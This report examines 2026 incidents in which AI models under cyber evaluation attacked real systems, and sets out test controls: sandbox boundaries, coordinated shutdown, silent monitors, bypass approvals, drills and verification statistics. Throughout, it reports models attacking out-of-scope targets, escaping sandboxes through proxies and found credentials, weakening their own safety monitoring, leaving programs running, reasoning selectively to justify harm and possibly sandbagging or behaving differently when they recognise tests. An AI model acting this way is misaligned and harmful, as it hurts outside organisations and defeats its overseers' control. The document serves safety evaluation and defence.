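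|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in both columns, but the results differ on whether the newer ones are still a serious problem. This is partly because Anthropic also counted lesser steps, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tries to draw out bad behaviour. AISI counted only the last stage of an attack. Among the models that appear only in AISI's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra reached that stage in 32% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 in none.

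Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they stated that their environment was simulated. They were right, since the environment was a replica. If the replica contained clear signs of this, such as human messages that another model had obviously written, then the models' inference was sound and the rate of severely harmful actions may overstate the danger on the real internet.

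AISI recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour in a replica as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 also said that real people were part of a simulation, so the claim is a poor excuse. A replica can show what a model will do once it believes that nothing is real, but it is a much weaker guide to how often the model will wrongly believe this.

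Anthropic's single-turn replays give another reason for caution about the newer models, because good judgement in one situation did not guarantee good judgement in another, at least for Opus 5. The replays started from one decision point in each of three transcripts. Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every replay from Mythos 5's transcript, about half of those from Opus 4.7's and almost none of those from the research model's. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in roughly 75–85% of replays at all three points.

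### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic viewed its incidents as mainly an operational failure because the false statement in its prompts arguably made it reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic also saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

By September, it had concluded that the models showed two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when doing so could cause harm.

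As in July, Anthropic still found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so the two assessments differ partly in what they count as misalignment. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin cites a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back. The phrase about goals could be literally true and still mislead readers, because a model can do serious harm while pursuing exactly the goal its evaluators gave it.

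The September interpretation is better supported for Mythos 5, which changed its answers depending on who would read them but hardly changed its actions in response to the evidence. It also fits Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it knew to be real. Support is weaker for the early Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less and which repeatedly tried to leave. The operational failure was still a cause of all four incidents.

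Anthropic's training decisions may have contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises meant to teach respect for boundaries, partly because employees found that version much more usable. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Many of Anthropic's training environments are also simulated, which may bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

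Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information, and allows the initial eight weeks to be extended. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. An October METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covers the company's August risk report and relies on that report alone, so it does not establish which reading of the incidents is right.

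### Why a separate test mode may weaken a test

If models act differently when they believe a situation is simulated, a separate test mode could undermine the tests it is supposed to make safe. The argument has three premises:

1. A test predicts behaviour in production only if the model behaves the same way in both.
2. A model that recognises a test may behave differently.
3. A separate test mode may be recognisable.

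It follows that separating test mode from production may make a test less informative.

The requirement of equal behaviour matters most for claims about what a system tends to do. A capability test only has to show that a model can do something, so the break-ins on AISI's practice network would count even if the models knew that the network was simulated. A model that recognises a capability test can still spoil it by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which models did this.

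There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. Aonzo and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who used simple classifiers on the internal activity of open models to separate test prompts from real ones, and Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), who found that test recognition grows predictably with model size. But a model could recognise a test without behaving differently.

In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem examined whether awareness of being tested changes how models behave. They located the internal activity associated with this awareness in several open reasoning models, then strengthened or weakened it. This significantly changed how safely the models behaved, and the effect differed from model to model. Because the researchers intervened on that activity, the result is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

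The 2026 investigations suggest that whether a model behaves better or worse depends on what it recognises about its situation. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would otherwise refuse, as in Anthropic's replica, but one that suspects its conduct is being tested tends to behave better. AISI found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack. The same replica can therefore make one model look more dangerous than it is and another look safer than it is.

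This makes the apparent progress since Mythos 5 harder to interpret. In AISI's scenarios, the possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's samples. It came up much more often with the later Claude models, which attacked far less. AISI cannot tell how much of their improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic's experiment with additional training does not resolve this, because it also measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios. GPT-6 Astra's results are even harder to interpret. In 89% of AISI's samples, its output stated that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the replays.

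Aonzo and colleagues compare the problem to malware analysis. Malicious programs often check whether they are running in an analyst's virtual machine and do nothing harmful if they are, so analysts have learned not to trust a program just because it behaves harmlessly under analysis. The comparison is a useful warning about method, but it describes the models less well, since malware is designed to hide and Anthropic found no concealment in its incidents. Aonzo and colleagues also stress that behaviour can differ between test and deployment without malicious intent.

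A model can recognise a test mode from visible changes, such as a different system prompt, a missing tool or an oddly fast reply. Classifiers and log monitors are invisible to the model until they intervene, so switching them off need not change anything it sees. Evaluators can therefore set many safeguards differently in tests than in production without making the tests look less real.

Evaluators who want a test to predict behaviour need a simulation that the model cannot distinguish from the real world. But a model that cannot tell the two apart also cannot be trusted to notice when a supposed simulation is real. As simulations become more realistic, the model's judgement becomes less able to protect outsiders, unless the model takes the same care in both settings.

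### Hiding the mode, assuming reality or stating the scope

One reply is to tell operators, but not the model, whether a run is a test. A console or log can carry a clear label that the harness keeps out of the prompt. This would help staff judge an alarm and, unlike Anthropic's prompts, would not require telling the model anything false.

Aonzo and colleagues point out that an agent may still detect a test from traces of the harness in its files, in the list of running programs or in the timing of replies. They suggest running the same task in several versions of the harness and reporting the worst result. They also propose "shadow executions", in which the agent uses services that resemble production while a gate holds back irreversible actions. Both methods would make hidden differences in behaviour easier to find. However, malware analysts have been improving the disguises of their test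 environments for decades, and evasive malware has also become better at detecting them.

Evaluators could instead tell the model to treat every system as real. The replays give this limited support. When told plainly that a host was live, Mythos 5 did not take its original route, but Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and attacked anyway. Taken literally, the instruction would also stop a model from attacking its practice target, which would make a hacking exercise impossible. The evaluator therefore has to list the systems that the test authorises as exceptions.

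Telling the model truthfully which systems are in scope is the most promising of these replies. It works whether the model believes its surroundings are simulated or knows they are real, because neither belief changes which systems are in scope. It also doesn't have to reveal that the model is being tested, since real security work has a defined scope too. Anthropic thinks the models in its July account would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had explained what was in and out of scope.

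A model may not follow a stated scope. AISI's scenarios named a target as in scope, and Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to someone else in 60% of samples. Many of the runs in these investigations involved tasks that were impossible or that the model had already failed at, which is when a model is most likely to look beyond the scope. Repeating the scope throughout a run would probably help, given how well a fresh reminder worked. But if the production system does not repeat it, the test will measure a more careful system than the one users get.

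## Controls that a test needs of its own

A model can know the scope of a test and still attack outside it, so outsiders need protection that works regardless of what the model believes. Lu's outer boundary can provide this protection while evaluators relax safeguards inside the sandbox, but only if the tested system cannot change that boundary.

### An inner and an outer boundary

In Lu's design, the sandbox holds the agents under test, any agents that help run the test, and the practice machines. The monitors, the stored logs and the fixed rules that permit or block actions sit outside the sandbox but inside the outer boundary. An agent that prepares tasks or reviews results gets no more trust than the agent under test, and neither should be able to alter these controls.

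A second boundary adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose a sandbox and an outer network block each fail in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if a tenth of the sandbox's failures come from a faulty settings file that also disables the outer block, both fail in about one run out of 900. Anthropic's tests had this kind of problem, because the prompt and the staff's reading of the logs relied on the same false belief about the internet. AISI's July runs did not meet Lu's condition, since no boundary separated the agents from the internet.

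Lu also compares controls in evaluation with controls in deployment. Deployment controls operate throughout the system and block unsafe actions before they do harm. In an evaluation, the protective controls have to sit outside whatever is being tested, so that relaxing a safeguard does not expose anyone to harm. An evaluator with a few high-risk runs can also record more and investigate doubtful events, whereas a company with many customers has to limit false alarms.

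Test and production safeguards differ most in when to intervene. If an agent escapes an inner sandbox but remains in a controlled environment, evaluators may let it continue to see whether it finds another route or recruits another agent. In production, the same escape would require an immediate block. According to Lu, evaluators must still stop any activity that could affect real people or systems, exceeds the agreed limits of the test, or has become too hard to monitor.

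A monitor must send nothing back to an agent to watch it without influencing it. Claude Code's auto mode gives an agent the reason for denying an action, which helps a customer's agent but changes the behaviour an evaluator wants to measure. Lu's "silent" monitor collects its records through a one-way channel and reports only to people and to the controls that end a run. In training, feedback could do longer-lasting damage, because a model might learn to avoid whatever sets off the monitor. Anthropic built a classifier to catch escape attempts during training and adapted its design so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

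### Stopping an agent and the work it started

Because an agent's programs and scheduled jobs can keep running after the agent stops, Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown. The environment records everything each agent starts or delegates, and the agents cannot edit this record. Before stopping an agent, the shutdown controller uses the record to disable any task that would start when the agent's regular signal stops. It also cancels running programs and scheduled jobs and revokes the permissions they used. Finally, it has to deal with saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work later.

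If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work too, which is usually acceptable in a test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a related conclusion about agents in general, from a May 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services.

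OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI has connected to every research job that runs a model, including evaluations, so that a job can be stopped from outside. An operator or a monitor tells the system which job to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that when that job next requests model output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. A temporary cache of earlier permissions can delay the refusal by up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service recovers.

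This stop command does not rely on each job's own shutdown code. In Anthropic's January run, the harness failed to carry out the model's request to abort, but a person or a monitor could still have ended the run with a similar command. However, Control Room stops model output, and a program that an agent has already launched may keep running without it. Evaluators therefore still need the rest of Lu's shutdown, though even a complete shutdown cannot undo a change to another organisation's system.

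### The controls and the errors they prevent

Separate accounts keep a mistake in a test from reaching production systems. If an evaluator runs a test with a staff account, the model may gain access to everything that employee can use. An account created for one run, with access only to the practice machines, limits the damage. Separate accounts can also prevent someone from doing ordinary work with test settings still in place. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

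Anthropic also asks its testing partners to keep API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, outside the test environment. A program beyond the agent's reach can add the key to each request. This keeps the agent from taking the key and using it to run an unmonitored model, a danger that the US practices of October 2026 single out.

A list of permitted network connections guards against an unnoticed open route like Irregular's, but each permitted connection is still a possible way out. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut most of its research systems' outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its testing agents then found weaknesses in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since fixed the faults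 and tightened its network restrictions. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

The scope defines where a model may act. Anthropic now asks partners to phrase it as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains valid even if someone misconfigures the network. A misconfiguration can make the statement "You do not have internet access" false, and a model that detects the error may become unsure what is real. Anthropic also asks partners to give the scope to the monitor, which must alert a human and end the run if the model goes outside it.

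Checking fictional names against real ones protects strangers who share the target's name. The scope and the monitor should also use addresses, in case the check misses a match.

A working exit keeps a model from searching for other targets when an exercise is broken. Anthropic also asks partners to confirm beforehand that each task can be solved. The exit is still needed because a solvable task can become impossible during a run, as the research model's task did.

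The person on call needs to know whether an alert comes from a test, and also which safeguards are off, which connections the test may use and how to stop it. In June, OpenAI's staff knew that the alert came from a test and still let the run continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also makes pausing the default. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

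An agent can do a lot in half an hour. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which implies roughly 56 to 190 actions an hour. At that rate, an agent would take between 28 and 95 actions in the half hour the teams spent deciding, but at most two in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs. People can respond in less than half an hour. When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An agent working at the same rate would still take at least 17 actions in those 18 minutes.

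It would be safer to pause automatically and let the person decide whether to resume. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend an alert that can do this.

### Rules for a bypassed safeguard

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants have long had to bypass safeguards, which means taking them out of service while the plant keeps running, usually to test or repair them. IEC 61511, the IEC's standard for the process industries, allows a bypass only if someone with the authority approves it. The plant may continue running only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures, such as an extra operator watching a gauge, reduce the risk enough. The plant also sets a maximum time for the bypass, shows operators that it is on, and records it in a log. Written procedures cover how staff restore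 the safeguard.

People can easily neglect the last step. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, an independent switch should have stopped a tank from filling when the fuel rose too high. The switch's test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but nobody had fitted one, so the switch did not work. The tank's ordinary gauge had also stuck, so petrol overflowed, and the explosion injured 43 people. UK regulators found that the people who installed and operated the switch had not understood what the padlock was for.

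These rules suit AI evaluations well, except that a time limit gives less protection. In a plant, a time limit reduces risk because dangerous conditions are rare. If a safeguard has to act once in ten years on average, the chance that it will be needed during an eight-hour bypass is about 1 in 11,000. Testers cannot count on this in a hacking test, because the model spends the eight hours looking for weaknesses. A time limit still prevents a forgotten bypass from lasting for weeks, but the compensating measures have to be strong enough from the start.

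The approval rule matters more for an agent than for a valve, because an agent may change its own safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. An instruction to finish a task or repair an error should therefore never count as approval to relax a safeguard. Only a named person outside the run should be able to give that approval, through an account that neither the agent nor the harness can use. The engineer who runs the test can request the change but should not approve it alone, since they want the run to succeed. But anyone involved, including the model, should be able to stop a run without approval.

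### A one-page test record

An evaluator can fit these rules and controls on one page. In the invented example below, a company tests whether its unreleased model can take over the network of Ostrevane Freight, a fictional small shipping firm.

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | Capability: the model can gain administrator control of a network of 14 machines |
| Safeguards off | Cyber classifiers on input and output, because they would end the exercise at its first instructions |
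| Safeguards on | The model's refusal training, the network block, the live monitor and the outside stop command |
| Approval | The evaluation lead requests the bypass; the security director, who does not work on the test, approves it |
| Time limit | 12 January, 09:00 to 17:00; the test account expires at 17:00 |
| Scope | Scanning, password guessing and break-ins at 14 listed addresses; everything else is out of scope, whatever its name |
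| Names | Staff search company registers, web domains and software registries for "Ostrevane" the day before and again at 08:30 |
| Accounts | New for this run and valid only on the practice machines; the API key stays outside the sandbox |
| Network | One connection, to the model's API through a monitored gateway; no internet |
| Compensating measures | The monitor has the scope and ends the run at any attempt to connect elsewhere; an engineer watches throughout |
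| Exit | A command that asks for a reason and carries no penalty; the scorer counts exits separately from failures |
| Outside stop | Cuts off model output and cancels everything the agent has started; any member of staff may use it |
| On call | One named engineer and one deputy, both with a copy of this page |
| Indication | "TEST: CLASSIFIERS OFF" on the operators' screens and in the logs, but not in the prompt |
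| Restoration | At 17:00 the deputy closes the account, deletes the machines, checks that the classifiers are on again and signs |

At 11:20, a practice machine crashes and the model uses its exit. The evaluation lead repairs the machine and wants to continue until 20:00 to make up for the lost time. The approval ends at 17:00, so the lead has to ask for a new one. The security director sees on the page that both people on call go home at 17:00.

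A shared record could also have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. If one company expected internet access and the other expected none, they could not have agreed on what to write under "Network". But the record shows only what people intend, and its network entry could be as wrong as the statement in Anthropic's prompts, so someone still has to test the connection before the run.

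### What governments and developers have adopted

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for responding to AI incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The document uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

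The practices introduce the term "control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The National Law Review points out that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They also recommend canaries, which are decoys placed where no agent should go. An agent that touches one has left its permitted area, so the alert does not require anyone to judge the agent's intentions.

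| | US practices | Anthropic's requirements for partners | OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and related rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | A strict list of permitted connections, through a monitored gateway | No internet by default; one connection, to the model's API | No live internet in frontier training |
| Before a run | Senior leadership must be satisfied with the risk | The partner checks the isolation and has the model try to escape, under close supervision | A safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release |
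| Stopping | Automatic shutdown of the affected runs and a pause for similar agents | A monitor ends any run that leaves its scope | Model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision |
| Who has to comply | Nobody; the practices are voluntary | Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards | OpenAI itself |

Anthropic's requirements are the most useful of these for setting up a hacking test, because they cover the prompt and the task as well as the network. The US practices are more useful after something goes wrong. Under them, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network lists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident.

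OpenAI's ban on live internet access applies to training, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic also allows exceptions and works with its partners to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This condition is demanding, since Anthropic's earlier monitor was poor at recognising attacks by Mythos 5.

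The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, has published guidance on securing AI testing environments, which Lu cites alongside the US practices. In broader advice on AI agents, the directorate (2026) recommends isolating them, using overlapping layers of security and increasing their autonomy only as confidence in them grows. Its annual threat report in October listed model testing among the new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

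### Objections to the controls

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If that figure held for AISI's network test, monitoring would add about $400 to the $2,000 cost of twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs, a small sum compared with the harm one break-in could do. Rebuilding research systems costs much more. In August, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and many of its jobs were still on hold.

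Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He also doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. The objection is strong against isolating a whole data centre, but much weaker against running one hacking test on a closed network. Adler's doubt about acting alone supports common rules, since a company's rivals would then face the same delays.

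Isolation also makes tests less realistic. OpenAI has built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its agents, which suits tasks that involve finding and reading information. It is less suitable for studying how an agent treats other people, because nobody is there to answer a message or refuse a request. Evaluators would have to simulate the people as well, and a model might notice. For capability tests, at least, live access often seems convenient rather than necessary, since AISI's December test did without it.

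The US practices are voluntary, so a company in a hurry can ignore them. They may still carry some legal weight, because the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under an accord with the White House, and has signed agreements with four outside organisations, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. These commitments depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. Australia plans to go further with a proposed law, described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), that would require security controls at every stage of development and rapid reporting of incidents, with significant penalties. The government has not yet published a draft or a starting date.

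Outside parties get the least from these reforms. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half reached an outside party. The co-founder has a commercial interest and somewhat overstates the case, since the US practices do ask developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. But notification comes after the harm and can come late. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about a breach of the government's Medicare portal. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, according to the article, so after a delay that long their investigators would have had less than a week to save the evidence.

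## Checking which safeguards are active before, during and after a test

The record for the Ostrevane Freight test lists a network block, a live monitor and an outside stop command as on. An evaluator could honestly write that and still run the test with none of them working, because people call a safeguard "active" based on very different kinds of evidence.

### Declared, configured and observed

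A safeguard is declared active if there is a statement that it is on, whether in a document, in a prompt or from a colleague. It is configured as active if its settings have the right values, and observed to be active if somebody has triggered it and seen it take effect.

| Safeguard | Declared | Configured | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network block | The prompt states that there is no internet | The firewall's rules allow one destination | A server outside receives nothing when each machine tries to reach it |
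| Stop command | The instructions mention it | The harness offers it and an approval rule allows it | The run ends and its programs disappear |
| Classifier | The release notes describe it | The settings apply it to this traffic | It blocks a harmless trigger message from a user's account |
| Monitor | The test record names it | It receives the logs | A planted violation makes the on-call engineer's phone ring |

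The only way to know that a safeguard works is to observe its effect. From May 2025, Anthropic deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but a flag intended for internal use switched off the blocking on its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges before the gap closed in April 2026. The same flag switched off the logging of suspicious text, so the empty log made it look as if there was none. Confirming that Anthropic had deployed the classifiers would not have revealed the problem, but sending a harmless trigger message from a contractor's account would have shown that nothing blocked it.

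A test in which nothing bad happens is evidence that a safeguard works only if the safeguard had something to block. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) tested two safeguards in their software, which lets agents change some of their own settings. To test the first, a gate that blocks risky actions, they showed models six hostile web pages. The models attempted no harmful actions, so the gate never had to act. The second safeguard refuses changes to the settings that limit an agent. It let through no changes in 167 cases, which is much stronger evidence because the models attempted a change in 65 of them.

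Reading the settings can reveal faults that a short trial would miss. A ten-minute trial would have shown the practice target for Anthropic's research model running normally, but anyone who compared the target's 24-hour limit with the length of the runs could have predicted that it would shut down.

### Before a run

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists developing a tested protocol for evaluations with modified safeguards as an open research problem. Evaluators can start checking safeguards without one, because the incidents of 2026 show fairly clearly what to check first.

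Evaluators have to test for internet access from every machine in the exercise, including the targets, and with every account and password it contains. Testing only from the machine where the agent starts would have exposed the open route in Claude Opus 4.7's case, since its container had direct access, but could easily have missed the routes in the other cases. According to Anthropic, the internal research model reached the internet through its target machines, as the early Claude Opus 4.6 had done in January, and Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it found inside the exercise.

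The evaluator sets up a server on the public internet, has each machine try to contact it by name and by numeric address, and then reads the server's log, which is the best evidence of whether a machine got through. An error message on the practice machine is weaker evidence, because a mistyped address also produces one. The evaluator should first contact the server from an ordinary computer to confirm that it can receive connections. Similarly, before Hossain and Mahmud called any model, they bypassed their safeguard and confirmed that the software would save each forbidden change. Otherwise, a change that was impossible anyway would have counted as a success for the safeguard.

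People try only the routes that occur to them, so Anthropic also asks its testing partners to have the model under test check the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The partner runs this check without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, since a successful escape could otherwise cause the accident that the check is meant to prevent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators placed within a company could make such attempts too, and extend them to supporting services. OpenAI's models escaped in July through one such service, a package proxy, which agents use to download software.

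A stop drill has to run from end to end. An engineer starts the real harness with the settings of the planned test and has a simple scripted agent launch a program and schedule a job for ten minutes later. The agent then issues the stop command. The drill succeeds only if the run ends, the program stops and the job never starts, so the engineer has to wait the full ten minutes and inspect the machines directly instead of relying on a confirmation message from the harness. The engineer then repeats the drill with the operator's stop and the outside stop. One such drill in January's configuration would very likely have exposed the failed abort command, because a misconfiguration tends to cause the same failure every time.

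The monitor also needs a drill, such as an attempt to reach an out-of-scope address that the evaluator owns. The on-call engineer should know that drills happen but not when. An unannounced drill is much safer here than it was in Hawaii, because if the engineer mistakes it for a real incident, little more than a test run is lost.

### During a run

New routes can open while a test is running, so evaluators need evidence that doesn't come from the agent or the harness. A gateway at the edge of the test network can record every connection that leaves through it. If a connection appears in the gateway's records but not in the harness's log, something the harness doesn't track made it, perhaps a background program. A connection that appears only in the harness's log may have failed, or it may have left by a route the gateway doesn't cover, which would be worse.

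Harness logs can also look normal when the harness is faulty. Hossain and Mahmud recorded the requests that their software sent to the models and found that it was putting messages in the wrong order. After the first step of each turn, the user's message appeared below the actions that the model had taken in response to it, but the transcripts didn't show this. In 23 of 36 replies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 said that the change had been made before the user asked for it, compared with 4 of 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5. An evaluator who compared the two models without knowing about the harness's fault could have blamed Sonnet for it.

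The evaluation system in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build AI systems, keeps an external log that the agent can neither read nor write. This prevents the agent from hiding its actions by editing the log, but any errors in what the harness emits would still be recorded there. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the US practices of October 2026 recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. They also recommend using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, that can check one another.

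Outsiders still don't know whether anyone had network records of the Irregular tests. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. It also asked, for the second time, whether staff at either company had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July. Anthropic acknowledged in July that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, but that doesn't answer these questions.

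Network records show outbound connections, but they may not show how far an agent got inside the boundary. Marked decoys, which the US practices call canaries, can help show this. An evaluator might leave a fake password on the machine that hosts the sandbox and an unused login page on a neighbouring network. If each decoy has a unique mark, an alert shows which boundary failed. The decoys have to be placed where the task never leads, or they become part of the exercise. The evaluator should also access each one before the run to confirm that it raises an alarm.

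Even then, an untouched decoy is weak evidence that nothing crossed the boundary. Anthropic's research model could easily have broken into an outside company's application without encountering a decoy.

### After a run

Cleaning up after a test can destroy evidence. If the deputy in the Ostrevane test deletes the practice machines at 17:00, this removes any leftover programs along with the traces of what they did. Under the US practices, operators should preserve test environments as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA. The deputy should therefore copy the logs first and, if anything in them is unexplained, disconnect the machines instead of deleting them.

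The evaluator should next look for running programs, pending tasks and schedules on every machine that will remain after the test, including those that host the sandbox. The evaluator should also try to log in with each credential and confirm that the system rejects it, because a settings page may list an account as closed while an existing session still works.

The evaluator can't clean up some leftovers alone, such as the accounts that Claude Mythos 5 registered during its run and the credentials it took. Only the services and companies concerned can disable those, so the evaluator has to tell them. Material from one run can also affect the next. While attacking the real company, Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Those accounts would have been an early sign of the problem if anyone had been checking.

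Finally, staff restore the production safeguards and trigger each one in the production configuration. Antivirus programs treat a harmless standard file as a virus so that customers can check whether the protection is on. A developer could similarly choose a harmless phrase for each classifier to block and send it by every route that users take, including apps, APIs and contractor platforms. The check should also confirm that each block appears in the log.

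This method covers only the routes on the developer's list. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out the human feedback platforms. A check based on that report would therefore have skipped the one route where the classifiers were off.

### The independent verifier

The people who set up a test are poorly suited to check it, because they tend to test what they remember building. Lu proposes an independent verifier, a person or program that checks whether a safety control works against criteria set in advance. Neither the agents nor the software under inspection can change these criteria or the supporting records. After a shutdown, for example, the verifier looks for running processes and pending tasks without relying on the shutdown controller's report. It records what it checked, the evidence it used, and what it could not resolve.

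Evaluators need to check the safeguards again after any change to the relevant configuration. In an emergency, they stop the agent before checking, because the delay would give it more time to act.

A verifier can confirm only the conditions it has checked, and its evidence may be poor. Formal independence also helps little if the verifier starts with the same false belief as everyone else. An auditor who used only documents to compare the Irregular environments with Anthropic's understanding of them might have approved a statement that there was no internet access. Trying a connection would have revealed the fault without the auditor having to know what either company had agreed to.

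Outside verifiers have fewer reasons to overlook a problem. The US practices recommend independent external auditors, drills and channels through which outsiders can report incidents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Anthropic has also tried a much less independent reviewer, its own model Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether a draft of its August risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. In 24 minutes, the model produced criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair and published, including that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. The review was useful, but it compared the draft with records and did not trigger any safeguards. The model's output also noted that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

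### What 300 successful drills prove

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 stop drills and all of them succeed. The true failure rate *p* could still be above zero. If the drills are independent, the chance that all 300 succeed is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If a command works in all 300 drills, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, because a command that failed more often than that would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once. When no drill fails, dividing three by the number of drills gives the approximate bound, so 30 drills give about 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. A single failure in 300 drills raises the bound to about 1.6%.

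The number in the formula has to be the number of times something called on the safeguard. In Hossain and Mahmud's experiment, the 65 cases with an attempt would give a bound of 4.5%, while all 167 cases would give a misleading 1.8%. The bound matters little there because a fixed rule in the code determines the refusal, but most safeguards are more complex.

The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real use. Hossain and Mahmud tested a written instruction that named six settings and prohibited agents from changing them. In 36 requests that used those names, the agents made no forbidden changes with the instruction and 17 without it. In 36 requests that only described what the user wanted, they made 10 with the instruction and 8 without it. An evaluator whose drills used only the listed names would have reported a perfect record and missed the instruction's failure on the other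 requests.

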